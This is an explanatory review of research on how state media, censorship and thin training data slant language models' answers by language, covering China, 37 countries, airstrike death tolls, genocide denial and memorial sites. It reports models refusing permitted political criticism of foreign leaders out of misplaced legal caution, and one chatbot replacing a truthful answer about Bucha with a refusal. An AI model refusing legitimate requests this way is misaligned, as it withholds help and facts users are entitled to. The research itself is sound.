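The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained all the saved versions in the same way to answer questions. GPT-4o then compared their answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have judged the saved versions' answers more favorable about half the time.

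After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favorable, but less so. The researchers asked the original model and the versions trained on 64,000 documents whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news called China's system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

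The two kinds of news covered similar topics, so subject matter can't explain why scripted articles had the larger effect. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese. It carried over most to traditional Chinese, then to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which matches the order of how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. The effect also reached English.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of state news on a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the state news at the end of its pretraining, and recent examples influence a model more than earlier ones. In commercial training, companies would mix the same articles with a vast amount of other text. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles what companies do.

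### The same questions in Chinese and English

If state media affects commercial models in the same way, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. The researchers first tested this with GPT-3.5. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could judge them without knowing the language of the question. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

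The researchers then used AI judges to compare answers to a larger set of 828 questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in six countries. For China, the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The share was higher for the larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

Some models also wrote more favorably in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. The results for Russia and North Korea fit with the influence of Chinese media, which tends to treat both governments as friends, but pride in one's own country would not explain them.

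Researchers' questions may not resemble those of ordinary users, so the team repeated the test with 952 real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The answers were again more favorable in Chinese.

In a sample of WildChat conversations, half of the requests written in Chinese about Chinese politics were for text such as school essays and work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A favorable answer is not always a failure, since a student writing an essay for a teacher in Beijing may want the official tone, though someone trying to find out what happened has more reason to object.

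### Thirty-seven countries

The same mechanism should affect other countries where the state controls the media. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. This criterion includes Vietnam but excludes Spanish-speaking countries, since models learn Spanish from the media of many countries. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders.

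The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favored its government. In the freest countries, the language made little difference or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern generally held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the same local languages, and the pattern disappeared. This makes it unlikely that models simply write more positively about politics in some languages than in others.

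### Why no single study settles the matter

Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own," because each result has another possible explanation. CulturaX is a public collection, and companies may filter their own data more carefully. Memorized phrases show that a model was trained on the text, but not that the text changed how it answers questions. The Llama experiment shows such a change, but only in small models trained in an unusual way. The difference between languages may exist because people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do. Countries with little press freedom also differ from free ones in many other ways, including how much people write online in their languages.

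Each study resolves a doubt that another leaves open, and state control of the media is the only explanation that would account for all six results. I am more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size. Even the ordinary web pages made Llama 2 more favorable to the Chinese government, so answers in Chinese and English would probably still differ if a company could remove every scripted article. Some of that remaining difference may also come from state control, since censors decide what stays on the Chinese web.

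The slant in American models is also much weaker than in Chinese ones. In a comparison with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favorable to China for 99% of the questions.

Chinese state media can shape the answers of American models without any plan by Beijing to do so. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, reports no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models. State media usually publishes its articles for free, while many independent newspapers charge for access, and some, like the New York Times, have sued to keep their articles out of training data. A developer who collects freely available text will therefore get a lot of state media. Now that governments can see this effect, they have a reason to produce such text to influence models.

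Official text other than news can have a similar effect. A smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules used in more than 59 countries found strong signs that public health authorities influence models' answers in the local language. The mechanism itself is neutral and may help users when the local authority is right.

### The same tests on newer models

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and in that time the companies retired most of the models it covered. The researchers therefore repeated several studies on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

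In *Model Audit*, the part of the researchers' website that repeats the comparison between Chinese and English, all nine models wrote more favorably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The difference was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 59%, where 50% would mean no difference, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. One described China's political system with the party's phrase "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares the models with each other in the same language, ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favorable to China in both languages. A test that only compares languages can therefore miss a model that has the same slant in all of them.

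The pattern across countries also held in the newer models. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language tended to favor its government. Across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China, the correlation was −0.89, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. That is very strong for a comparison between countries, but it doesn't show what causes the pattern.

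The new results are not directly comparable with the old ones because, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the researchers now use different AI judges and leave out any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions about the 37 countries, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third, so its result is based only on the rest.

The newer models also completed far more of the memorized state phrases. This is unsurprising because larger models generally memorize more, but part of the increase may come from a change in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the new models, but not the older ones, to continue the text without comment.

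### When the training text leaves things out

The six studies mostly concern leaders, institutions and political systems, not past events. We cannot predict what a model would write about June 1989 from its favorable answer about the National People's Congress, China's legislature. State media hardly mentions the Tiananmen killings, so to explain models' answers about them, we also need to know how models respond to subjects that censors have removed from text.

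Ahmed and Knockel are researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship. For their 2024 paper, *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, they searched the Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from 325 of them. They also asked American chatbots ten sample questions in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

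When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about Tiananmen Square in simplified Chinese characters, it described the square's size, buildings and parades. It mentioned the "famous student protests in 1989" but not the army or the dead. In traditional characters, it gave much of the same information but added that the authorities had used troops against the demonstrators and caused many casualties. The answer in simplified characters is an example of soft censorship, though a reader would find nothing false in it. These were early examples, and the researchers presented them as a reason for a larger study.

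In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven American models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects sensitive in China. They took 582 from lists of keywords that Chinese companies block and 500 from a US database of political prisoners, and chose the other 65 themselves. For comparison, they asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They asked each question ten times in each script.

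Comparing the two scripts avoids a weakness of comparing Chinese with English, because the sentences have the same words and grammar and need no translation. But mainland China and Taiwan differ in culture as well as censorship, and models have seen different amounts of text in each script. The ordinary nouns help distinguish censorship from culture, because a cultural difference should often affect them too, while censorship should not.

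The researchers had to score more than 200,000 answers, so they built a program called CensorshipDetector to tell whether a Chinese text resembles censored writing. They trained it on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia whose editors must register under their real names and whose articles are reviewed before publication, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The program gives each text a score between 0 (like Wikipedia) and 1 (like Baidu Baike).

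The classifier could tell new articles from the two encyclopedias apart almost perfectly, but it might have done so by recognizing their house styles. The researchers therefore tested it on news articles, which it had not been trained on. It correctly classified 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media and 87% of 2,032 from the Chinese edition of the New York Times, or 91% overall. This is good evidence that it detects more than encyclopedia style. However, it measures only resemblance, so it cannot identify which fact an answer has left out.

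Another program measured how opinionated each answer was, on the theory that censorship leaves blander text. The table shows where the answers in simplified characters differed from those in traditional characters by more than chance would explain:

| Model | Closer to censored text: sensitive subjects | Closer to censored text: ordinary nouns | Less opinionated: sensitive subjects | Less opinionated: ordinary nouns |
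|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | No | No |

The clearest evidence of censorship bias is when a model's answers resemble censored text more in simplified than in traditional characters for sensitive subjects, but not for ordinary nouns. Five of the seven models have one such result, and none has two. Llama's answers resembled censored text more in simplified characters even for ordinary nouns, so censorship is probably not the reason. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the program classified a substantial share of the two Claude models' answers in traditional characters as censored, but almost none of their answers in simplified characters.

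Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show evidence of censorship bias. All seven do meet the study's criteria, but the criteria are generous. Any significant difference in refusals between the scripts counts as possible evidence, even though the models together refused more often in *traditional* characters, 9,835 times compared with 7,850. The researchers also ran 56 statistical tests on the sensitive subjects without adjusting for the number of tests, although most of the results were significant, which chance alone would not produce. The evidence of bias is fairly strong for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models, and weaker for the others.

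The researchers also asked the questions in English and told the models to answer in one of the two scripts. This reduced the bias in most models but did not remove it, so the language of the answer seems to matter as well as the language of the question. In this test, Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed some differences on sensitive subjects that did not appear for ordinary nouns.

### Chinese speakers outside China

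Most American chatbots are unavailable in mainland China without a way around the Great Firewall, so the people most exposed to this slant are Chinese speakers elsewhere. The slant depends on the language of the question, so someone in Toronto who writes in simplified characters may get an answer shaped by Chinese state censorship. The same applies in Singapore, where schools teach simplified characters and many users have never lived under Chinese rule.

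Ahmed and colleagues point out that Chinese emigrants mostly read Chinese-language news from outlets outside the mainland. If they choose chatbots in the same way, they will prefer an American one and may trust it because it is not Chinese. Some emigrants left China to escape political persecution. Nobody seems to have studied how emigrants use chatbots, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Users who read both Chinese and English can compare the answers in each language, but those who depend most on Chinese can't. Companies could translate every question into English without users seeing it. That would hide the difference between languages, as Waight and colleagues note, while leaving state text in the training data. It would also give Chinese speakers the slant of English-language sources.

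Chatbots that search the web can pick up state media while answering, so a company that cleaned its training data would still have this problem. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using ten false claims that favor China. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language. The test used only ten claims, and it measured whether chatbots repeat falsehoods, not whether they leave out events.

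American models can also apply a foreign government's restrictions when a request is about that country. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the Oversight Board's tests, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against insulting the monarch or other criminal restrictions. That looks more like misplaced legal caution than a slant absorbed from state media. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

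## Questions about mass killings asked in different languages

Whether an answer is too favorable to a government is partly a matter of judgment. A death toll is easier to check, because the number of people who died in an airstrike does not depend on the language of the question. If a model gives different numbers in Hebrew and Arabic, at least one is wrong. Most claims that people use to deny genocides are likewise false in any language.

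In 2023, researchers began testing how chatbots answer questions about mass killings in different languages. Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in those early tests, so the results mostly describe older models. They are still the most detailed evidence of how the language of a question can change what a user learns about a mass killing.

### Airstrikes in the language of each side

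Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of violent events. They asked the model how many people died in each airstrike, giving its date and place. One question was about a strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza on August 21, 2014.

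The researchers asked every question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. The languages were Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes, and Turkish and Kurmanji, a widely spoken form of Kurdish, for the Turkish ones. ChatGPT's own model translated the questions and answers, and native speakers checked a sample. The researchers also told the model to act as an expert in quantitative military history, because it too often answered without an exact number when given a more ordinary instruction.

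The death tolls in the answers were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points).

These percentages are easy to misread. If the model reports 100 deaths in Arabic, "34% lower" suggests 66 in Hebrew. But Steinert and Kazenwadel divided the difference between the two numbers by their *average*, not by the larger number, so that extreme answers would distort the result less. With *h* for the Hebrew figure, the calculation is:

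(100 − *h*) ÷ ((100 + *h*) ÷ 2) = 0.34

100 − *h* = 17 + 0.17*h*

*h* = 83 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 71

For every 100 deaths reported in Arabic, a typical Hebrew answer to the same question about the same event reported about 71. The uncertainty range is about 63 to 79, so the gap is large even at the upper end.

The amount of text in each language can't explain the gap, because the gap had the same direction in both conflicts even though the attacker's language is the smaller one in the first and the larger one in the second. Hebrew has about nine million speakers and Arabic about 380 million, while Turkish has several times as many speakers as Kurmanji.

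GPT-3.5 also gave what the researchers call evasive answers, in which it denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. They report 50 in Hebrew compared with seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish, but don't make clear whether these are counts or percentages. The average gap of 34% excludes these answers. Counting each one as zero deaths would raise it to more than 50%.

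When asked in Turkish about a Turkish airstrike on Kurds, the model surprisingly often evaded the question by describing 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This description apparently came from an event in February 2021, when the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, executed 13 Turkish captives.

The descriptions also differed when the researchers asked more broadly what had happened in each strike. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and dead children six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. In Kurdish, the model mentioned dead children ten times as often as in Turkish, but it used "terrorist" only 8% more often in Turkish.

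### Faulty recall and missing news

An obvious explanation is that each side's newspapers bias the death tolls they report and the model repeats them. Steinert and Kazenwadel tested this for Arabic by searching a large news archive for Arabic reports from the day of each strike and the three days after it, and recording the death tolls.

The death counts in the Arabic newspapers matched those in the database, which come largely from international media, so the newspapers did not exaggerate. GPT-3.5 gave significantly higher counts than the newspapers in both Hebrew and Arabic. Its Hebrew figures were lower on average because they were less inflated, not because they left out deaths.

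The researchers attribute the inflated figures to the way a model recalls rare facts. GPT-3.5 learned which words tend to occur together. A strike that killed two people might appear in a handful of articles, while a strike that killed dozens, or the total for a whole war, appears in thousands of articles that use much the same words. Asked about the small strike, the model tends to give the more widely reported number. The deadliest strikes get the most coverage in the language of the people attacked, which would raise the Arabic and Kurdish figures further.

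Media bias played a part, mostly through missing coverage. For the 50 Turkish strikes, the researchers found only one Turkish report with a death toll, and it gave one death where the database had five. A model with almost no Turkish coverage to learn from could easily deny an event or describe a better-known one instead. State pressure on the Turkish press may be one reason for the lack of reports, but the study did not examine it. The archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so the researchers could not compare the two sides' newspapers directly. The explanation for the evasive Hebrew answers is therefore inferred from the Turkish case.

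In this study, a model's answer can look like soft censorship even though nobody withheld anything from the model. The inflated numbers came from poor recall, and the denials probably came from a gap in news coverage.

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict. GPT-4 again gave higher death tolls in Arabic and Kurdish and evaded the question more often in Hebrew and Turkish, but ten strikes per conflict are too few to measure the gap between languages. It evaded less often than GPT-3.5 but also gave fewer exact numbers.

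Current chatbots can search the web, which ought to help most with this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six of them 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were based on that day's reports from six regional BBC services, including Arabic, Russian and Turkish, and concerned details such as exact figures, places and times. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the best three systems answered 94% to 96% correctly. Accuracy was lower in Hindi, and it fell sharply when a question contained a small false assumption.

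The airstrike questions would be harder because they concern events years in the past with several competing death tolls, and because they lack the multiple-choice answers that Suzgun and colleagues offered. If no Turkish newspaper reported an airstrike, the chatbot would also have to search in other languages to find a report of it.

### Denialist claims about four genocides

In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova ran the earliest of the larger tests on historical atrocities, reported in *High-Risk Memories?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 questions about Second World War killings in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and compared the 666 answers with accounts by Western and Ukrainian historians. The best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian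 were fully accurate about 30% of the time or less.

The chatbots also did better on well-known events. They did best on general questions about the Holocaust and usually did well on Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where the Germans shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941. They did worse on less-known killings such as the Lviv pogrom of the same year. Makhortykh and colleagues asked each question only once per chatbot and language, so small differences may be due to chance.

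A year later the leading models were considerably better. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, on November 11, 2024. Specialists wrote nine questions about each of four atrocities, based on deniers' claims. One was whether the greed of Ukrainian peasants had caused the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 that killed millions in Soviet Ukraine. The models had to answer yes or no and give a reason.

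The researchers asked everything in English and in one other language. For Cambodia, they also wrote two of the Khmer questions in a second version with "Yuon", a derogatory word for the Vietnamese. This came to 370 answers, of which 37 were wrong:

| Atrocity | Second language | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | Ukrainian | 90 | 2 |
| Holocaust | German | 90 | 5 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda, 1994 | French | 90 | 10 |
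| Cambodian genocide, 1975–79 | Khmer | 100 | 20 |

In a repeat of the test in March 2025, 96% of the yes-or-no answers were the same, so the errors were not mainly due to chance.

A wrong answer in this table is not necessarily denial. Asked about Majdanek, a German camp in occupied Poland where about 80,000 people died, Gemini answered in both German and English that this estimate was exaggerated. Its German answer was merely pedantic, explaining that the exact figure was 78,000, which a historian of the camp calculated in 2005. Its English answer added a real distortion, that only about half of the victims were Jewish, while the museum at the site puts the share at about three quarters. Llama accepted in English that the Red Cross had reported only 300,000 deaths in German concentration camps, though it called the number too low. The Red Cross never published such a figure.

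Eight of the ten errors about Rwanda came from a single question. It asked whether an international tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, whom many consider the mastermind of the genocide, of conspiracy to commit it. The tribunal convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity but not of conspiracy. People who deny that the genocide was planned cite this, so a model that wrongly reports a conspiracy conviction contradicts the deniers' argument.

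### Echoes of denial and failures in Khmer

The language of the question made the most difference for Cambodia. Because of the extra versions, the models gave more answers in Khmer (55) than in English (45). Eighteen of the Khmer answers were wrong, or about one in three, compared with two of the English answers, or about one in 22.

Some of the Khmer answers repeated claims that people in Cambodia really make. Llama answered that the Vietnamese had created the genocide, although Vietnam's invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power. Other answers described the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes, or blamed the killings on one bad faction. Ulloa and colleagues trace these ideas to Khmer Rouge propaganda and to the rhetoric of later Cambodian politicians, including some in the opposition who were themselves victims of the regime. A model could have learned them from ordinary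 Khmer political writing, and a reader would have no reason to think it had misunderstood the question.

Other answers came from Mixtral, which could barely use Khmer. It left the yes-or-no field blank or broke the required format. When asked whether the Vietnamese had committed the genocide, it replied "Angkor Wat", the name of Cambodia's most famous temple. It replied "Channel" when asked whether "genocide" was the right word. Six of Mixtral's Khmer answers had changed from wrong to right in the March repeat, so it accounted for at least six of the original 18 errors.

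The two kinds of failure can overlap. Mixtral also wrote that the Khmer Rouge regime could have saved Cambodia had it not been for some minor mistakes. On its own, that statement defends mass murder, but the model may have been restating one of the questions, which asked whether the regime would have helped Cambodia if a few minor things had not gone wrong. When an audit consists of denialist claims, a model that repeats its prompts will appear to endorse denial.

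The published answer key gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, but a footnote in the same paper correctly explains that the Khmer Rouge Tribunal found that they did. The key is probably a misprint, since the researchers criticize answers that ignore the tribunal's finding, and scoring with the wrong key should have produced more than two errors in English. Still, the Khmer questions included two versions of this one, so it would be worth recounting the errors.

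Claude wrote in Khmer that the term "genocide" was not entirely correct because the Khmer Rouge had not set out to kill a specific ethnic group. This answer leaves out the Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority, whom the tribunal recognized as victims of genocide. But most of the dead were ethnic Khmer, and the tribunal did not class their killing as genocide. The researchers use "Cambodian genocide" in a broad, non-legal sense for all the deaths.

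The most likely reason for the poor results in Khmer is a shortage of text, since Khmer makes up about 0.12% of the web by one estimate. Ukrainian makes up only 0.44%, yet the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English. Perhaps 0.44% is enough, or perhaps Ukrainian text contains less denial of the Holodomor than Khmer text does of Cambodian history. Testing the models in Khmer on an undisputed subject, such as Cambodia's geography, would help separate the effects of weak language skills from those of slanted sources.

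### When two different answers can both be acceptable

Asked in English whether "genocide" accurately describes the killing of Europe's Jews, all five models answered yes. Asked in German, Mixtral and Llama answered no. Ulloa and colleagues attribute this to German usage rather than denial. They explain that Germans use the word less often for the Holocaust because many feel it fails to capture how exceptional the crime was. On this view, "no" means the term is too weak, but an English speaker who read only the translated answer would think it meant the term was too strong.

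The explanation based on German usage fits Mixtral's answer, which cited the difference between the German terms, but not Llama's, which objected that the question gave the years as 1930 to 1950 instead of 1933 to 1945. The other three models answered yes in German, so German usage does not require a "no." Without the reason, a bare "no" will mislead German readers too.

Rwanda poses a different problem because the government's account is itself disputed. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the mostly Tutsi rebel army that ended the genocide, has governed the country since 1994 and treats almost any mention of atrocities against Hutus as denial of the genocide against the Tutsi. In 1996 and 1997, its forces pursued Hutu refugees into eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and killed many of them. A 2010 United Nations report concluded that a court might find some of these attacks to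 be genocide if the facts were proved.

The specialists' key gives "no" as the correct answer to whether Tutsis committed genocide there. Llama answered in French that the massacres could be described as genocide but that this was still controversial, and in English it also stressed that people dispute what happened. Ulloa and colleagues scored both answers as wrong but conceded that they were "not inaccurate". They add that the other models' certainty deserves as much skepticism. An audit that treats a government's version as the standard would lower a model's score for mentioning real victims. But deniers also use those victims to argue that there were two equal genocides, so a model that mentions them when asked about 1994 can also mislead.

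A reasonable way to tell variation from distortion is to check whether the answers in two languages can both be true. If they can, they differ in wording or emphasis. For example, an Arabic answer that mentions dead children and a Hebrew answer that mentions Hamas may both describe the same strike accurately. If the answers contradict each other about whether an event happened, who did the killing or how many died, at least one is false. Some cases remain unclear, because an answer can omit the perpetrator even when every sentence in it is true.

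Such differences are in the source text before any company trains a model on it. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) compared how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe the parties to 158 wars since 1900. The editions differed systematically on wars that involved their own communities, though not always in favor of the home side, and were much alike on other wars. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) gives a starker example from Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940. Romanian articles regularly mention the Soviet deportations, while Russian ones largely omit them. By the test above, the Russian text is a distortion if it leaves readers thinking that nobody was deported.

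*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports almost perfect agreement across languages on a statement about the Holocaust in Romania. Answers in Russian differed strongly from the consensus on a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, as did answers in Hungarian on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War. This suggests that models can answer consistently across languages about a well-documented mass killing even when neighboring nations dispute much of the rest of their history.

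A chatbot can handle real disagreement by stating who claims what. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* tested a model on conflicting Romanian and Turkish accounts of a battle of 1462. When asked simply for a summary, the model tended to pick one side's version and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. It scored 1.00 when told to preserve the conflict and name the sources. This method works for a medieval battle whose outcome historians can't settle, but it would give a perpetrator's denial equal standing if applied to a massacre with bodies, witnesses and satellite images.

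### Memorials to the victims of dictatorship

Visitors to a memorial may ask a chatbot what the place means, and here a yes-or-no key is little use. González Cantera and Bonacchi (2025), in *ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes favours the voice of current governments*, questioned GPT-4o in Spanish and English about three sites:

- The Valley of the Fallen near Madrid is a vast basilica that the dictator Francisco Franco built partly with the labor of political prisoners. More than 30,000 dead from both sides of the civil war lie there, many brought without their families' consent.
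- The ESMA museum in Buenos Aires occupies a former navy school where the military regime of 1976–83 tortured and killed prisoners.
- A statue in Santiago commemorates Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile who died in the coup of 1973.

The questions started simple and became harder, and the language of the answers was then analyzed against the history of each place. GPT-4o tended to favor dominant, pro-capitalist and government-aligned views, often with far-right rhetoric, and the tendency was stronger in Spanish.

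A single censored press can't be the cause, since models learn Spanish from the media of many countries. The finding still calls for caution because the governments differed politically. Around the time of the study, Spain and Chile had left-wing governments, while Argentina had a right-wing one that disputed the accepted account of the dictatorship's crimes. Answers that sided with the government would therefore lean in opposite directions at different sites. The study relies on a close reading of one model's answers, and other scholars might classify some of the same sentences differently, but it detects slant in tone and framing that a yes-or-no audit would miss.

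### Softening is more common than denial

Ortu and colleagues measured that kind of slant on a larger scale, though only in English. They gave five mid-sized models neutral requests about contested events, and between 11% and 32% of each model's answers failed to match the factual account. Very few of these failures were outright denial, at most 4.2% for any model. In most models, the largest group of failures softened the event or left out its worst part. The researchers give the example of an answer that calls a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties".

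Requests for museum labels, commemorative speeches and social media posts also produced more such answers than requests for textbook chapters or fact checks. Short texts leave less room for the facts, and the dignified tone expected of a speech may discourage mention of the killers. A museum that uses a model to draft wall texts therefore has more reason for caution than a student who asks it to check a claim.

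The failure rate was 11% for events in Germany, 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union, 16% for Japan and 38% for Guinea, whose first president ran a brutal one-party state from 1958 to 1984. Each of these countries had at least 50 events in the collection. Guinea's high rate fits the Cambodian result, since in both cases there is less text in English and less international discussion. No professional historian helped build the collection, and most of its sources are Western, so it may be a less reliable standard for Guinea than for Germany.

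*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) also tests models on Japan's wartime record. One of its four disputes concerns the "comfort women", many of them Korean, whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery. Kim and Kim questioned GPT-4 and small models from Korea, China, Japan and the United States in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Answers to simple factual questions mostly followed the language of the question, but on the disputes the model's home country became more important, especially when that country was involved. The test had only 64 questions across all four disputes, and the models are old. Even so, Koreans can't assume that asking a Japanese model in Korean will produce the Korean account.

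*Echoes of Power* (2025) compared ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers about the Armenian genocide. Both accurately named the Ottoman government under the Committee of Union and Progress as the perpetrator, in almost the same words. This shows that a Chinese model does not blur every atrocity. The test was easy, because the question asked who had caused "the Armenian genocide" and so assumed that there was a genocide, which the Turkish state denies. A neutral question in Turkish about the events of 1915 would be a harder test.

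### Bucha and other tests from 2026

In February and March 2022, Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Russia maintains that Ukraine staged the scene. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes an audit of six chatbots, which were questioned in English, Ukrainian and Russian about the killings and six other subjects of Russian disinformation. Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, was an extreme case. It answered all seven questions in Russian, endorsing the Kremlin's position in six answers, but refused six of the seven in English.

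Samokhodskyi writes in a separate article that Alice's Russian-language answer about Bucha was that the massacre had been staged. He also recorded Alice producing a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The model could evidently produce the facts, so neither poor recall nor a lack of text can explain the refusal. The recording appears to show an output filter of the kind that Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese chatbots.

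DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used the Kremlin's terms in two of seven answers, for example calling the invasion a "special military operation". No Russian regulator supervises DeepSeek, so Russian training text is a more likely cause than an official order. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never endorsed the propaganda and answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly. In 5% to 19% of cases they presented an established fact as a matter of perspective. One wrote, for example, that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi, a Ukrainian policy specialist, asked only seven questions per language, so one answer changes a language's percentage by 14 points. The contrast in Alice's answers is too large for this to matter much.

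Two other recent tests show that the language gap persists in current American chatbots, at least on related subjects. In March 2026, ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about antisemitism and the war with Iran, and found the Persian answers weaker and vaguer than the English ones. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked who had invented various technologies and found that the language of the question could lead a chatbot to name an inventor from a country associated with that language. The effect varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can reduce it. The researchers warn that the same mechanism could lead chatbots to give each nation the account of a massacre that flatters it most.

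*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found little difference between languages. Researchers had models score countries' political histories over time, and the scores hardly changed when they repeated the exercise in the native languages of five of the countries. The models often reasoned in English whatever the language of the request, so translating the question did little to change the knowledge they drew on. A model that works this way should give death tolls that vary less between languages than GPT-3.5's did. It would also rely on English-language accounts of every atrocity, including those that survivors described mainly in Khmer or Kurdish.

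A user's language is only one clue to who is asking. In an expert test that Conspiracy Watch described in 2026, testers asked the same question about what Hamas did on October 7, 2023, when its fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel. They got opposing answers when they changed only the user's name. Comparing answers across languages would not have revealed this difference.

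## Russian and American chatbots on political leaders

Two large studies tested how chatbots answer questions about politicians and governments rather than past events. They are still relevant to history, because people often learn it through the lives of leaders, and they extend the evidence beyond China. One study includes Russian models. The other tests whether mostly American models will criticize foreign rulers, whom no American law protects from criticism. If those models also avoid criticizing them, a government's orders to its own companies can't be the only reason chatbots do so.

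### A question about each of 2,371 people

Noels and colleagues chose 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers who have Wikipedia articles in all six official languages of the United Nations. They analyzed what 14 models, mostly from 2024, wrote when asked "Tell me about" each person in each of the six languages the model supported. An AI judge compared the 156,486 replies with Wikipedia and marked 3.3% as refusals and another 8.8% as describing someone else. The researchers excluded the latter because a company is unlikely to train its model to make things up, so the study did not count false biographies as censorship.

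These are the refusal rates for some of the models:

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Russian | People born in Russia | People born in China | People born in the US |
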